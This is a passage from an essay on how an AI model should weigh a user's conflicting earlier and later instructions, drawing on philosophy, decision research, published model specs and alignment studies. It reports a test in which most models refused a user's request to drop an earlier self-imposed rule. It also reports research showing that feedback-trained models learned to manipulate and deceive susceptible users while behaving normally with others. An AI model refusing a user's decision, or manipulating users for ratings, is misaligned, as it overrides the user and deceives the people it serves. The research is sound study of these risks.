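If the user thinks $C^+$ is better than $C$ but not better than $S$, then $C$ and $S$ weren't equally good. Other philosophers agree but conclude that the options can't be compared, or that "better" is vague.

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that people can create reasons for themselves by committing to something. "Given" reasons are facts that count in favour of an option whatever the person wills, such as the fact that criticism catches errors. On her wider view, when the given reasons don't settle a choice, a person can put their will behind one option and so gain a further reason to choose it. Someone who could have been happy as either a lawyer or a philosopher commits to philosophy, and gains a new reason to turn down a law firm. The multiply resolvable gaps described earlier are the obvious place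 for such commitments, which would let the user, instead of the wording of the form, fill the gap.

Critics find it suspicious that anyone could create a reason just by willing it. Chang replies that the power works only where the given reasons leave the matter open, so nobody can use it to make a bad option good. If a bridge will depend on an engineer's calculations, it is unwise for the engineer to go without criticism, and committing to encouragement doesn't change that.

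Chang also distinguishes committing from picking or drifting. A user who ticked a box in March to get to the next page committed to nothing, and the same may be true of a user who snapped at the assistant in September. So her account shows that a constructed preference can be the person's own, but it does not show that every request expresses such a preference.

### An interest in getting what one chooses

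Sugden's defence of choice requires neither deliberation nor commitment. He, Infante and Lecouteux had argued that economists have no good reason to believe in an inner rational agent, so he needed another way to judge whether an arrangement serves people's interests. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that each person has an interest in opportunity, meaning the range of things they could get if they chose to. If $O$ contains every option in $O'$ and at least one more, $O$ gives the person more opportunity, and nobody has to know what the person would choose from either set.

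Sugden describes a person who takes responsibility for their past and future choices without requiring them to be consistent. Such a person may buy a bicycle in spring and sell it in autumn, and be glad they could do both. He also shows that competitive markets satisfy a version of the criterion even when the people trading have no consistent preferences.

The criterion distinguishes between ways of designing an assistant. A user might ask for challenge or support in March, and again in September. If the assistant follows the latest instruction, the user can have challenge both times, support both times, or one followed by the other in either order. If it holds them to their March choice, they can have only challenge both times or support both times. A user who never wants to change loses nothing under the more flexible design.

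People can be worse off with more options, for instance if they can't resist temptation or find choosing tiring. Sugden doubts that most people want anyone to restrict their future choices, and notes that economists tend to worry about other people's self-control. The harder objection is that opportunity isn't all that matters. A user who can switch off criticism at will may end up with worse work, which isn't a loss under the criterion. Sugden could accept this and say that the user should decide how good their work needs to be.

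### What the user has authorised

If the message is a decision, the assistant has to find out what the user has authorised. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how this differs from weighing evidence. Two people take a dispute to an arbitrator because they disagree about the reasons on each side. When they decide what to do, the arbitrator's ruling is supposed to replace those reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

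Suppose the assistant has watched the user all summer and is 80 percent confident that they would be happier with challenge. If the September message is evidence, this confidence might outweigh it. If the message has authority, the assistant may tell the user what it has noticed, but should still do as they ask.

The assistant needs to know whether the user wrote the request, which conversations it covers, how long it is meant to last and whether the user has withdrawn it. These questions have answers even if the user had no ranking in either month. HabitusMem's fields for scope and status would be useful for recording the answers, although Lu and colleagues designed them to help infer a hidden state.

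Evidence about what the user prefers still has a role, because instructions are often unclear. "Stop arguing with me" might mean "don't dispute my opinions" or "don't point out my mistakes", and the assistant has to use what it knows about the user to work out which they meant. It also has to make many small choices that no instruction covers, where it can only go by what the user seems to like. The view is therefore an incomplete guide to personalization, but in the March and September case the user did give instructions.

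### Why the later decision replaces the earlier one

The March form was a decision too, so someone who holds this view has to explain why the September message should override it. Moran's discussion of an example from Jean-Paul Sartre suggests an answer. A gambler has sincerely resolved to quit, but as he approaches the gaming table he finds that his resolution can't stop him. He can only wonder whether it is strong enough if he treats it as a fact about his psychology, whereas if he treats it as his decision, it has force only as long as he stands by it. By the same reasoning, the March instruction still counted in August because the user let it stand, and it stopped counting when they reversed it.

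This can seem to make resolutions pointless, since people make them to hold out when they feel differently. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), describes a resolution as an intention to do something together with an intention not to give in to the contrary desires one expects. The words "do not reassure me" on the March form may express such a resolution. If the user had written "just tell me it's good" one evening in June, the assistant could reasonably have reminded them of their earlier request.

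But a person can repeal a rule as well as break it. The plea in June would be the sort of lapse the March instruction was meant to prevent, while "from now on be supportive" is about the instruction itself. Similarly, when statutes conflict, the later one normally repeals the earlier, though courts are reluctant to find that a general law has repealed a specific one without saying so. If the March form had asked the assistant to check every proof for gaps, a general request for support might leave that instruction in force.

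The case is harder when a user tries to make a request irrevocable by adding "even if I later tell you to stop". Thomas Hobbes thought that this could not bind anyone, because a person who is bound only to themselves can release themselves. English law takes the same approach to wills. In *Vynior's Case* (1609), the judges remarked that someone who declares their will irrevocable can still revoke it.

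Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests one way around this problem. The nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to, even if he begs her. When he begs her in middle age, it is hard to say she is free to do as he asks. She made the promise to the young man she loved, and Parfit thinks she could regard that young man as someone the older man can't speak for.

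An assistant could act as the wife does, and some users might want it to. But few people change as completely between March and September as the nobleman fears he will, and the wife has a moral relationship with her husband that an assistant may lack. The law of agency is a closer comparison. A client can generally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, unless that authority protects the agent's own interest, such as a debt the client owes the agent. An assistant has no comparable interest in continuing to argue.

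Sugden's criterion doesn't favour such locks either. A user without a lock can already have challenge in both months by choosing it twice, so a lock adds no new sequence to the four already possible. It appeals because it makes that sequence more likely for someone who would otherwise give in. But this is a benefit only if the March choice matters more than the September one, and the criterion provides no basis for saying so.

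Current models differ in how they respond when a user asks to drop an earlier instruction. In *The lighthouse*, EshAlora (2026) gave nineteen models a story to act out over thirty messages, with the rule that every reply must end with a particular line. The opening message ruled out exceptions, even if the user later asked for one, and said that any such request would be part of the story. In message 28, the user stepped out of the story, said the test was over and asked the model to drop the rule. Thirteen models refused, four complied, and two had never followed the rule properly. Claude Opus 5, which complied, reasoned that earlier attempts to get round the rule came from within the fiction or posed as system messages, but this one came from the user, so the instruction was "yours to change". EshAlora ran each model only once, so the results don't measure how often a given model would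 refuse.

Hobbes would side with Claude Opus 5, but the models that refused had a better case than he would allow. The user had also said how to interpret a later request, much as actors might agree that "stop" is part of the scene and that only a certain word will end it. Such agreements are useful because people can still end them. The opening message in *The lighthouse* gave no such word, so taken literally, it left the user no way to change their own instruction. An assistant should therefore let the user change it once it is clear that they mean it.

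### Requests under pressure or in confusion

Not everything a person types is a decision. Someone else might be using the account, or telling the user what to write. The user might think "supportive" is a setting that makes replies shorter. In cases like these, the message doesn't authorise what it appears to, so the assistant should check before acting on it.

Being upset is different. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone is unable to decide. The test is whether they can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The September user probably passes easily, since they know what it's like to have the assistant argue with them and they want it to stop.

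The March form has to pass the same kind of test. If "challenge my arguments" was already ticked and the user clicked past it, they may have accepted a reasonable recommendation, but they hardly made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about cookies in 2019, ruling that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent.

Edelman (2021) proposes a more demanding standard in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. His example is Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. To judge whether her choice expresses her values, Edelman would ask what she was looking for in her search. She may have been looking for various ways to take responsibility for her family because she sees doing so as part of the person she wants to be. Or she may have been desperate for any job that paid. One of his tests is whether a person would gladly hand the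 task to a clone, since people tend to keep for themselves the things they find meaningful. He suggests that welfare calculations and recommender systems should count only choices that express a person's values.

If the user in September only wanted the arguing to stop, they would resemble Janet at her most desperate. But Janet has accepted the job, and an employer who cancelled her contract because it didn't express her values would leave her children hungry. Edelman's standard is meant to measure how well people's choices serve them, and it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to do what they ask. He also suggests asking people whether they wish their situation had been different. An assistant could ask this while complying, and the user might answer that they would have been happy with challenge if there had been less of it.

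On the view that a request is a decision, how a user came to want something, for instance through manipulation, matters only if it shows that the user didn't really decide.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its GPT models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. The October 2026 edition has five levels, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. Nobody can override the top level in conversation. Users can explicitly change principles at the "User" level, and context alone can displace a "Guideline". For instructions at the same level, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 edition, summarizes the rule as "Explicit > Implicit, then Later > Earlier". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new edition.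 The March and September instructions are both explicit and both come from the user, so the later one takes precedence under this rule.

An example in the new edition complicates this view. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both placing the order without asking and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. This fits the difference between breaking a rule and repealing it. The earlier request was meant to prevent orders like this one, and the user has said nothing about withdrawing it. If they had written "from now on, order me whatever I ask for", GPT would have much less reason to ask.

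Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. The cake example may be one of them, since a short question barely inconveniences the user. The right response would be less clear if the user had answered the same question every night for a month.

OpenAI's language leaves some doubt about whether an instruction has authority in itself or is evidence of what the user wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, which makes them sound like evidence. The new guidance on context gives the same impression. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how memories and past conversations should inform GPT's understanding of what people want.

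But better evidence can outweigh weaker evidence, and OpenAI doesn't let GPT overrule a user on those grounds. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can raise the possibility that they will regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to Raz's account of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company values human autonomy and doesn't want to judge what is good for everyone, a reason that Sugden would recognise. So GPT should use evidence to interpret an instruction and to choose what to mention, but leave the decision to the user.

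Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should attend to a person's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards and wellbeing, and respect their right to make decisions about their own life. If a business that uses Claude gives it two conflicting instructions, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one, regardless of which came first. Even if that rule applied to users, it wouldn't help much with the September message, because it isn't clear whether challenge or support is the more cautious choice.

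The January text also lets users ask for blunt feedback without diplomatic softening, so it treats bluntness as their decision. Presumably they should be able to switch it off too. But a model that also attends to deeper goals and wellbeing will sometimes treat a request as evidence, and has more room than GPT to hesitate over the September request. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

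### A new standing instruction

If a request is a decision, the assistant should become supportive in September and stay that way in October without a trial period. It should record that the user has withdrawn the March instruction, which doesn't mean the instruction was wrong about them.

The user has authorised only what they asked for, which was for the assistant to be supportive and stop arguing. That needn't include saying that a broken proof works. Under the revised Model Spec, users can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America notes that GPT shouldn't infer such a wish from what it thinks they would like to hear. If the September user asks whether a flawed argument works, the assistant should tell them kindly that it doesn't. If it can't tell whether they still want to hear about serious mistakes they haven't asked about, it should ask once and remember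 the answer.

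## The view that the way a preference was formed decides its weight

People who hold the last of the five positions can accept that the user had no settled ranking in March or in September, and still give more weight to whichever answer the user formed in a better way. They give less weight to a request typed in irritation than to one the user has thought about for a week, whereas the two have the same authority if a request is a decision.

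Slovic's remark that truth resides in the process comes from a discussion of decision analysis, in which an adviser takes a client through a hard choice step by step. When nobody knows the right choice beforehand, the adviser can't be judged on whether the client found it. Slovic asks instead that the steps be transparent, logical and not arbitrary. He also thinks quite different justifications for a medical decision could be equally legitimate, provided the patient has thought them through.

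### Architects and archaeologists

*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) sets out such steps for a problem in environmental law. American polluters had to pay for the damage they did to lakes and wildlife, and economists often estimated that damage in dollars by asking people what they would pay for a cleaner environment. Gregory and colleagues thought that people cared a great deal about lakes but didn't already have a dollar value for them in mind.

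One of their reasons was a 1979 study in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000, and another compared it with a loss of $10,000. Their answers were almost identical. For example, people on average rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the larger loss and 0.89 times as serious as the smaller one. The two groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of 100.

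If the dollar value doesn't exist until someone asks for it, a survey can't be judged by whether it matches an existing value, though it can still construct one badly. Gregory and colleagues therefore want survey designers to work as architects, who build something new, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

Their method has four steps. Suppose someone has dumped a pollutant into Lake Michigan. The analyst first asks small groups with different interests, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses, what they care about. Dead fish may mean ugly beaches, less genetic diversity and fewer fishing jobs. Experts supply the facts, so nobody has to understand the biology in order to say what matters to them. Next, each group scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 on each concern and says how much the concerns matter relative to one another. The analyst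 then adds up the weighted scores:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the score of outcome $x$ on concern $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that concern. Adding is valid only if the value of doing well on one concern doesn't depend on the others, so the analyst has to check that it doesn't. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see whether the result changes.

The analyst also looks for contradictions along the way. If someone says an improvement on scale A is worth twice as much as one on scale B, and one on B is worth four times as much as one on C, then an improvement on A should be worth eight times as much as one on C. The analyst asks whether the person believes that.

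An assistant could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose the user scores challenge at 90 for catching mistakes and 30 for keeping them motivated, and scores support at 40 and 80. If $w$ is the weight on catching mistakes and $1-w$ the weight on motivation, challenge totals $30+60w$ and support totals $80-40w$. Challenge scores higher whenever $w$ is more than one half. For a user who cares three times as much about mistakes as about motivation, the totals are 75 and 50, and modest changes to the scores won't reverse that order. A user who wavers around one half learns that the question is close, which is useful to know before giving a standing instruction, but the procedure doesn't settle their ranking.

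Listing the concerns also helps avoid leaving one out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out that someone who overlooks an important objective may ignore the information that would distinguish the options. In March, a user thinking only about being right had little reason to ask how an argumentative assistant would affect their willingness to keep writing.

Gregory and colleagues concede that every method of eliciting values, surely including their own, affects those values. They claim only that other people could inspect the record of how the values were elicited. Nobody can tell from a single dollar figure or tick on a form what the person was taking into account.

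### A building code

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison with architecture by proposing a "building code". It describes faults that can occur while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for preventing them. One such fault, described in a passage that Bond and colleagues quote, is solving the wrong problem, using options or objectives that wouldn't matter most to the person on reflection.

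Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which reply a user will like tonight should probably ask quickly, in the middle of a chat, because that is how the user will react. The same quick question is a poor way to help the user design a standing instruction for an assistant.

*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an early attempt to apply the code with two managers of oyster habitats. They practised the judgement tasks first with values supplied by the analyst, then on a familiar decision of their own, before turning to the oyster habitats. Their final weights seemed free of the prominence effect that appeared in the road safety study, which is encouraging, but only two people took part. Repeated markets have also made people more consistent,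 apparently by training them in some cases, so the managers' consistency doesn't show that their judgements about the oyster habitats were right.

### Consent to what the doctor helped to build

Under an older model of medicine, patients left decisions to their doctors. Many doctors now favour shared decision making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient takes primary responsibility. This seems to respect the patient's autonomy, and it protects the doctor from accusations of imposing an unwanted treatment.

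Slovic reports MacLean's point that doctors help to create the preferences they are supposed to respect. That point undermines this defence. Suppose a doctor says that 90 percent of patients survive an operation, and the patient agrees to have it. If the same patient would have refused on hearing that 10 percent die, the doctor can't claim to have simply deferred to what the patient wanted. The doctor's description influenced the decision, so deferring to that decision isn't neutral either.

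In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, MacLean (2006) still treats consent as fundamental, since it distinguishes employment from servitude and life-saving surgery from assault. He concludes that doctors have a harder job than the shared model suggests, and that getting real consent takes a longer and more interactive conversation than patients normally have.

Levy (2012) draws a bolder conclusion from similar psychology in *Forced to be free?*. He argues that because biases make it harder for patients to pursue their most important goals, constraining the consent procedure can increase their autonomy. An assistant built on this principle might make a user wait overnight before changing a standing instruction. But the delay would increase the user's autonomy only if the designer could tell which of the user's goals are most important, and a user who wants both to be right and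 to feel capable may not have decided which matters more.

The medical comparison fits an assistant uncomfortably well. Suppose that shortly before the September message the assistant had written, "You seem tired of criticism. Would you like me to be more encouraging from now on?" If the user agreed, the company could truthfully say that it was doing what the user asked, but like the doctor who mentioned only the survivors, its assistant may have influenced the choice by how it presented it.

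### Learning where a preference came from

Philosophers have proposed tests for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. On procedural theories of autonomy, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how they came to have it or how they regard it, whatever the preference is for. So someone can autonomously choose to enter a monastery and obey its rules.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman applies this idea to how a desire develops. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention. The person must also be minimally rational and not deceiving themselves, and their reflection must be unimpaired. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire, meaning that they would want to disown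 it, after sustained reflection on its history.

This test allows a good deal of arbitrary influence. Slovic describes a person with $5,600 in the bank who misplaces a $100 bill and takes comfort in thinking that $5,500 is not so different. They know this is only a way of looking at the loss and are glad to have thought of it. Similarly, a user who learns that an argument about commas led to the September message may not mind and may think the message was overdue. The same user might be furious to learn that the company had trained the assistant to wear people down until they asked for praise.

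A familiar objection to theories of this kind is that they lead to a regress. Harry Frankfurt suggested that people identify with a desire when they want it to move them to act. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that this further want is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as more the person's own than the first. If it needs endorsement too, there is no obvious place to stop.

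Research on constructed preferences strengthens the objection, because whether a user says "I don't mind how I came to want this" may also depend on how the question is worded. The user might give one answer to "Does it bother you that you wrote this on a bad evening?" and another to "Are you glad you finally said it?"

Christman's later version helps somewhat because it requires the person's acceptance to hold up across a variety of conditions. If the user repudiates the September request in every mood once they know its history, that counts against the request, even if they construct the judgement afresh each time. If their judgement changes with the wording, the test gives no result. One can also stop the regress by checking the reflection for faults such as lies, threats or exhaustion, without asking the person to endorse the reflection as well. But the result then depends mostly on which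 faults are on the list, and someone has to justify that choice.

### Rewards that the system can change

An AI assistant can talk to the same person every day, while a doctor may see a patient for only ten minutes. The assistant's developers may also train it on people's reactions, which could lead it to influence their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

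In a standard Markov decision process, a system takes actions, the actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues made the reward function part of the state, so the system's actions can change it too. At time $t$ a person has preferences $\theta_t$, which give a score $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$ to the action $a_t$ in the situation $s_t$. The designer has to decide whether to add up scores based on the person's preferences at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

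$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)\qquad\quad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\qquad\quad \sum_t R_{\theta_T}(s_t,a_t)$$

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose a user starts out liking challenge. For them a week of challenge is worth 6, a week of support 2, and a week of plain replies without either 5. One week of constant support turns them into someone for whom support is worth 9, challenge 1 and plain replies still 5. Over ten weeks the totals are:

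| What the assistant does | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by preferences at each moment | Scored by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always challenges | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always supports | 20 | 83 | 90 |
| Gives plain replies | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The assistant should challenge the user if it is judged by the user's starting preferences. Under the other two standards, it should spend a week giving them praise they don't want, because this turns them into someone easier to please. Adding up the scores of a person whom the assistant can alter creates an incentive to manipulate that person, even if nobody programs the assistant to do so.

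Kanwal and Tran summarize how common training methods fit the model. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, training on people's ratings favours later or retrospective ones, and many recommender systems favour whatever engages people at the moment. So a developer's choice of method affects which preferences get more weight, even if the developer has never considered the question.

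Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. In the example, always challenging fails because the converted user would score it at 10, and always supporting fails because the original user would score it at 20. Mixing the two also fails, so the assistant can give only plain replies.

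Later experiments made the incentive look less hypothetical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a check on the average user would have missed the problem. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones.

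### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran adopt the idea that preferences are a changing state and try to say which changes are acceptable. They accept that an AI system will influence what people want, as teachers and friends do, so they don't aim for neutrality. They call their approach Constructive Alignment.

They divide preferences into four layers. At the top of a person's mind are short-term wants, such as relief from criticism. Next come practical goals, such as finishing a paper, then commitments about what kind of person to be, and finally abstract values, such as achievement or security. The September message might express a short-term want and the March answer a commitment to facing criticism, though the March answer could also have been a guess about how to reach a practical goal.

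In their model, the next state of the world $x$, of the person's preferences $\theta$ and of the person's beliefs $b$ depends on the current state of all three, on the system's action $a$, and on the interaction structure $m$:

$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim \mathbb{P}(\,\cdot \mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

The last term, $m$, covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The March form belongs to $m$, and the assistant's objections over the summer belong to $a$. Designers and institutions control $m$, so keeping it separate makes it possible to ask whether a change in a user came from the assistant's replies or from the product around them. HabitusMem's equation had no variable for how the user is asked.

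The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing subject to five conditions. The one closest to this section's question limits influence. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline for comparison, such as minimal intervention. Then

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have under each. Kanwal and Tran put one cap on this distance at every step and another on its sum over time, so the system may not move a person too far or too fast.

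The size of the assistant's influence depends on the baseline. The user asked for objections, and six months of them may have made the user want support far more than they would have with no assistant. That would be a large influence, even though the assistant only followed instructions. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a tutor who argued as much would have left the user just as weary, the assistant's influence is close to zero by that comparison.

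Another condition is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person doesn't strongly regret how things went when looking back at the end. On its own, this condition is too easy to satisfy. Once converted by praise, the user in the table would happily endorse ten weeks of it, so the cap on influence has to rule that case out.

Inner coherence limits how far the layers may conflict over time. It doesn't alone determine which layer should give way, but Kanwal and Tran suggest adjusting practical goals to fit deeper commitments. This favours the more lasting layers, much as economists who purify preferences favour a person's reflective side. Joe's defenders could again ask why a small pleasure should always yield to a lasting concern.

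The condition they call epistemic integrity is that a system must not increase, on average, the factual errors that a person's preferences depend on. If the September user wrongly believes that nearly all of the assistant's objections were trivial, the assistant shouldn't encourage that belief to seem agreeable. The remaining condition, empowerment under uncertainty, is that a system must keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. An assistant that met this condition would switch to support without making it hard to switch back.

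Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure the distance between two states of preference, how large the caps should be and how to choose the baseline, and they say each choice involves a value judgement. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is a bad guide when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. For now, the conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a product than as something an engineer could compute.

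### Whether the standard needs a true preference

A critic can say that all these standards reintroduce the idea of a true preference under another name. Payne and colleagues appeal to what would matter most to people on reflection, and Levy to their most important goals. Kanwal and Tran do this more openly, since their system tries to improve a person's "true experienced well-being", which includes how far that person's preferences are satisfied. The critic asks what makes one process better than another if the user has no settled ranking to reach by reflection.

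John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes two kinds of fair procedure. In a criminal trial, the correct result is to convict the guilty, whatever happens at the trial, and the rules are good if they tend to produce that result. A lottery has no correct winner apart from the one a fair draw picks, but people can show that it was rigged without knowing who should have won.

Some faults in forming a preference are like rigging, as when a company lies about what a setting does, hides one of the options, or ticks a box that the user never notices. One can object to these without knowing what the user would otherwise have preferred, because they are bad ways to treat a person. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, identifies another fault that can be recognised without knowing the person's preferences. She argues that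 it is rational not to have a complete and stable ranking of everything one might want, but that it is fair to call someone irrational who favours a treatment that cures 80 percent of patients over one that fails to cure 20 percent. The two descriptions are equivalent whatever the person wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for justifying the standard this way. It argues that developers should align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, and not simply with people's preferences. We expect a doctor to explain the risks of an operation honestly, and this expectation doesn't depend on a theory about which operation the patient secretly wants.

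A process standard can disqualify an answer reached through a rigged process without relying on any idea of a true preference, but it can seldom rank two answers that both pass. For example, a user might give one answer while calm but inexperienced, and another while experienced but upset. Anyone who gives the calm answer more weight usually has in mind some interest of the user's that upset people neglect, such as the quality of their work, and is therefore already assuming what the user should care about most. People who use the standard to rank answers should say which interest they are assuming.

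### The form and the chat by the same standard

The March form meets only the minimum. The user answered it calmly but without experience. The form offered two options with nothing in between and didn't mention the drawbacks of either. If the answer came from a pre-ticked box, it should count for very little.

The user wrote the September message from experience, but also after a bruising exchange and without weighing what they would lose. The assistant's earlier conduct matters more than the user's mood. If the assistant had been needlessly harsh, or had been angling for permission to be nicer, the company should not treat the message as a preference the user formed independently. If the assistant was only doing what the user had asked and its objections were honest, the user's weariness was a reasonable response to them.

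If nobody manipulated either answer, neither deserves much weight as a permanent instruction. The September answer deserves slightly more if knowing what one is choosing matters more than being calm, which is plausible for a question about how to be spoken to every day. The assistant should therefore become supportive at once. On a quieter day, it should offer to discuss the question properly, covering the user's own concerns, the drawbacks of both styles, and options in between, such as hearing only about serious mistakes.

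The profile should then record both each answer and how the user reached it. Suppose a user thinks the question through in October and decides they want to be challenged, then in December, after another bad evening, types "from now on be supportive" again. On this view the October answer carries more weight, whereas someone who treats a request as a decision would let the December message replace it. The assistant should therefore stop arguing that evening, remind the user of their earlier reasoning, and ask whether they want to reopen the question. If they say yes, it still shouldn't refuse, because the user's authority to decide doesn't depend on how well they deliberate.

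Few users would tolerate the full procedure that Gregory and colleagues designed, which needs an analyst present throughout. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems right. A system can order oat milk without asking how the user came to want it, but three or four questions might be justified for a setting that governs months of criticism. If the user doesn't want to answer them, the September request stands, because pestering someone until they deliberate is also a bad way to form a preference.

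## How stable people's answers are over days and months

If people build a preference afresh each time someone asks, they should often give different answers to the same question on different days. Retesting them is therefore one way to check how common lasting preferences are, though an imperfect one. Someone may repeat an answer only because they built it twice in the same circumstances, and someone with a settled ranking may contradict it through inattention. But if people's answers change within two weeks, when they have learned nothing new, it is harder to believe that a preference lasted from March to September.

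### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. They judged 60 pairs in each session and could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise these pairs.

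The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder pairs, each patient had two advantages and the remaining facts were equal. In the last two, each patient had four advantages.

Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who were probably more patient than the people who dropped out and may have answered more consistently.

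Response stability measures how often a person gave their usual answer to a repeated pair:

$$\text{response stability}=\frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times they saw the pair}}$$

Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 80 percent. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 38 percent of the time over ten showings, so even on the hard pairs, most people were not answering at random.

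These rates still produce many contradictions. If a person departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, two of their answers to the same question will conflict 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At 6 percent, two answers will conflict about 11 percent of the time. A designer who treated every conflict as a change of mind would often be wrong.

People were less consistent on pairs that were close by their own standards, when they took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise. But random noise would also produce more contradictions on close pairs. Their measure of difficulty comes from a standard model of choice, in which

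$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and $d$ is how far patient A comes out ahead once the person has weighed all the facts. If $d$ is 3, the person chooses A 95 percent of the time. If $d$ is 0.5, they choose A only 62 percent of the time, even though the weight they give each fact never changes. The result therefore fits people who apply settled priorities imperfectly as well as people who work out their priorities again for each pair.

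### Tired or wiser

Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people changed how they decided. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model to the 60 answers and used it to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs. They then compared the predictions from different sessions:

$$\text{model stability}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models from two sessions agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 85 percent of pairs and chance would give 50 percent, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Two models of a person whose preferences hadn't changed would still disagree on some pairs because each is based on only 60 answers, but this alone wouldn't make the disagreement grow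 with time.

The researchers then split the sample at the median on each measure, creating four groups. About half the participants therefore count as unstable on each measure, however stable the sample is as a whole.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of how they decided | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on few facts at first and on fewer later |
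| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They used more facts at first, then also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted |

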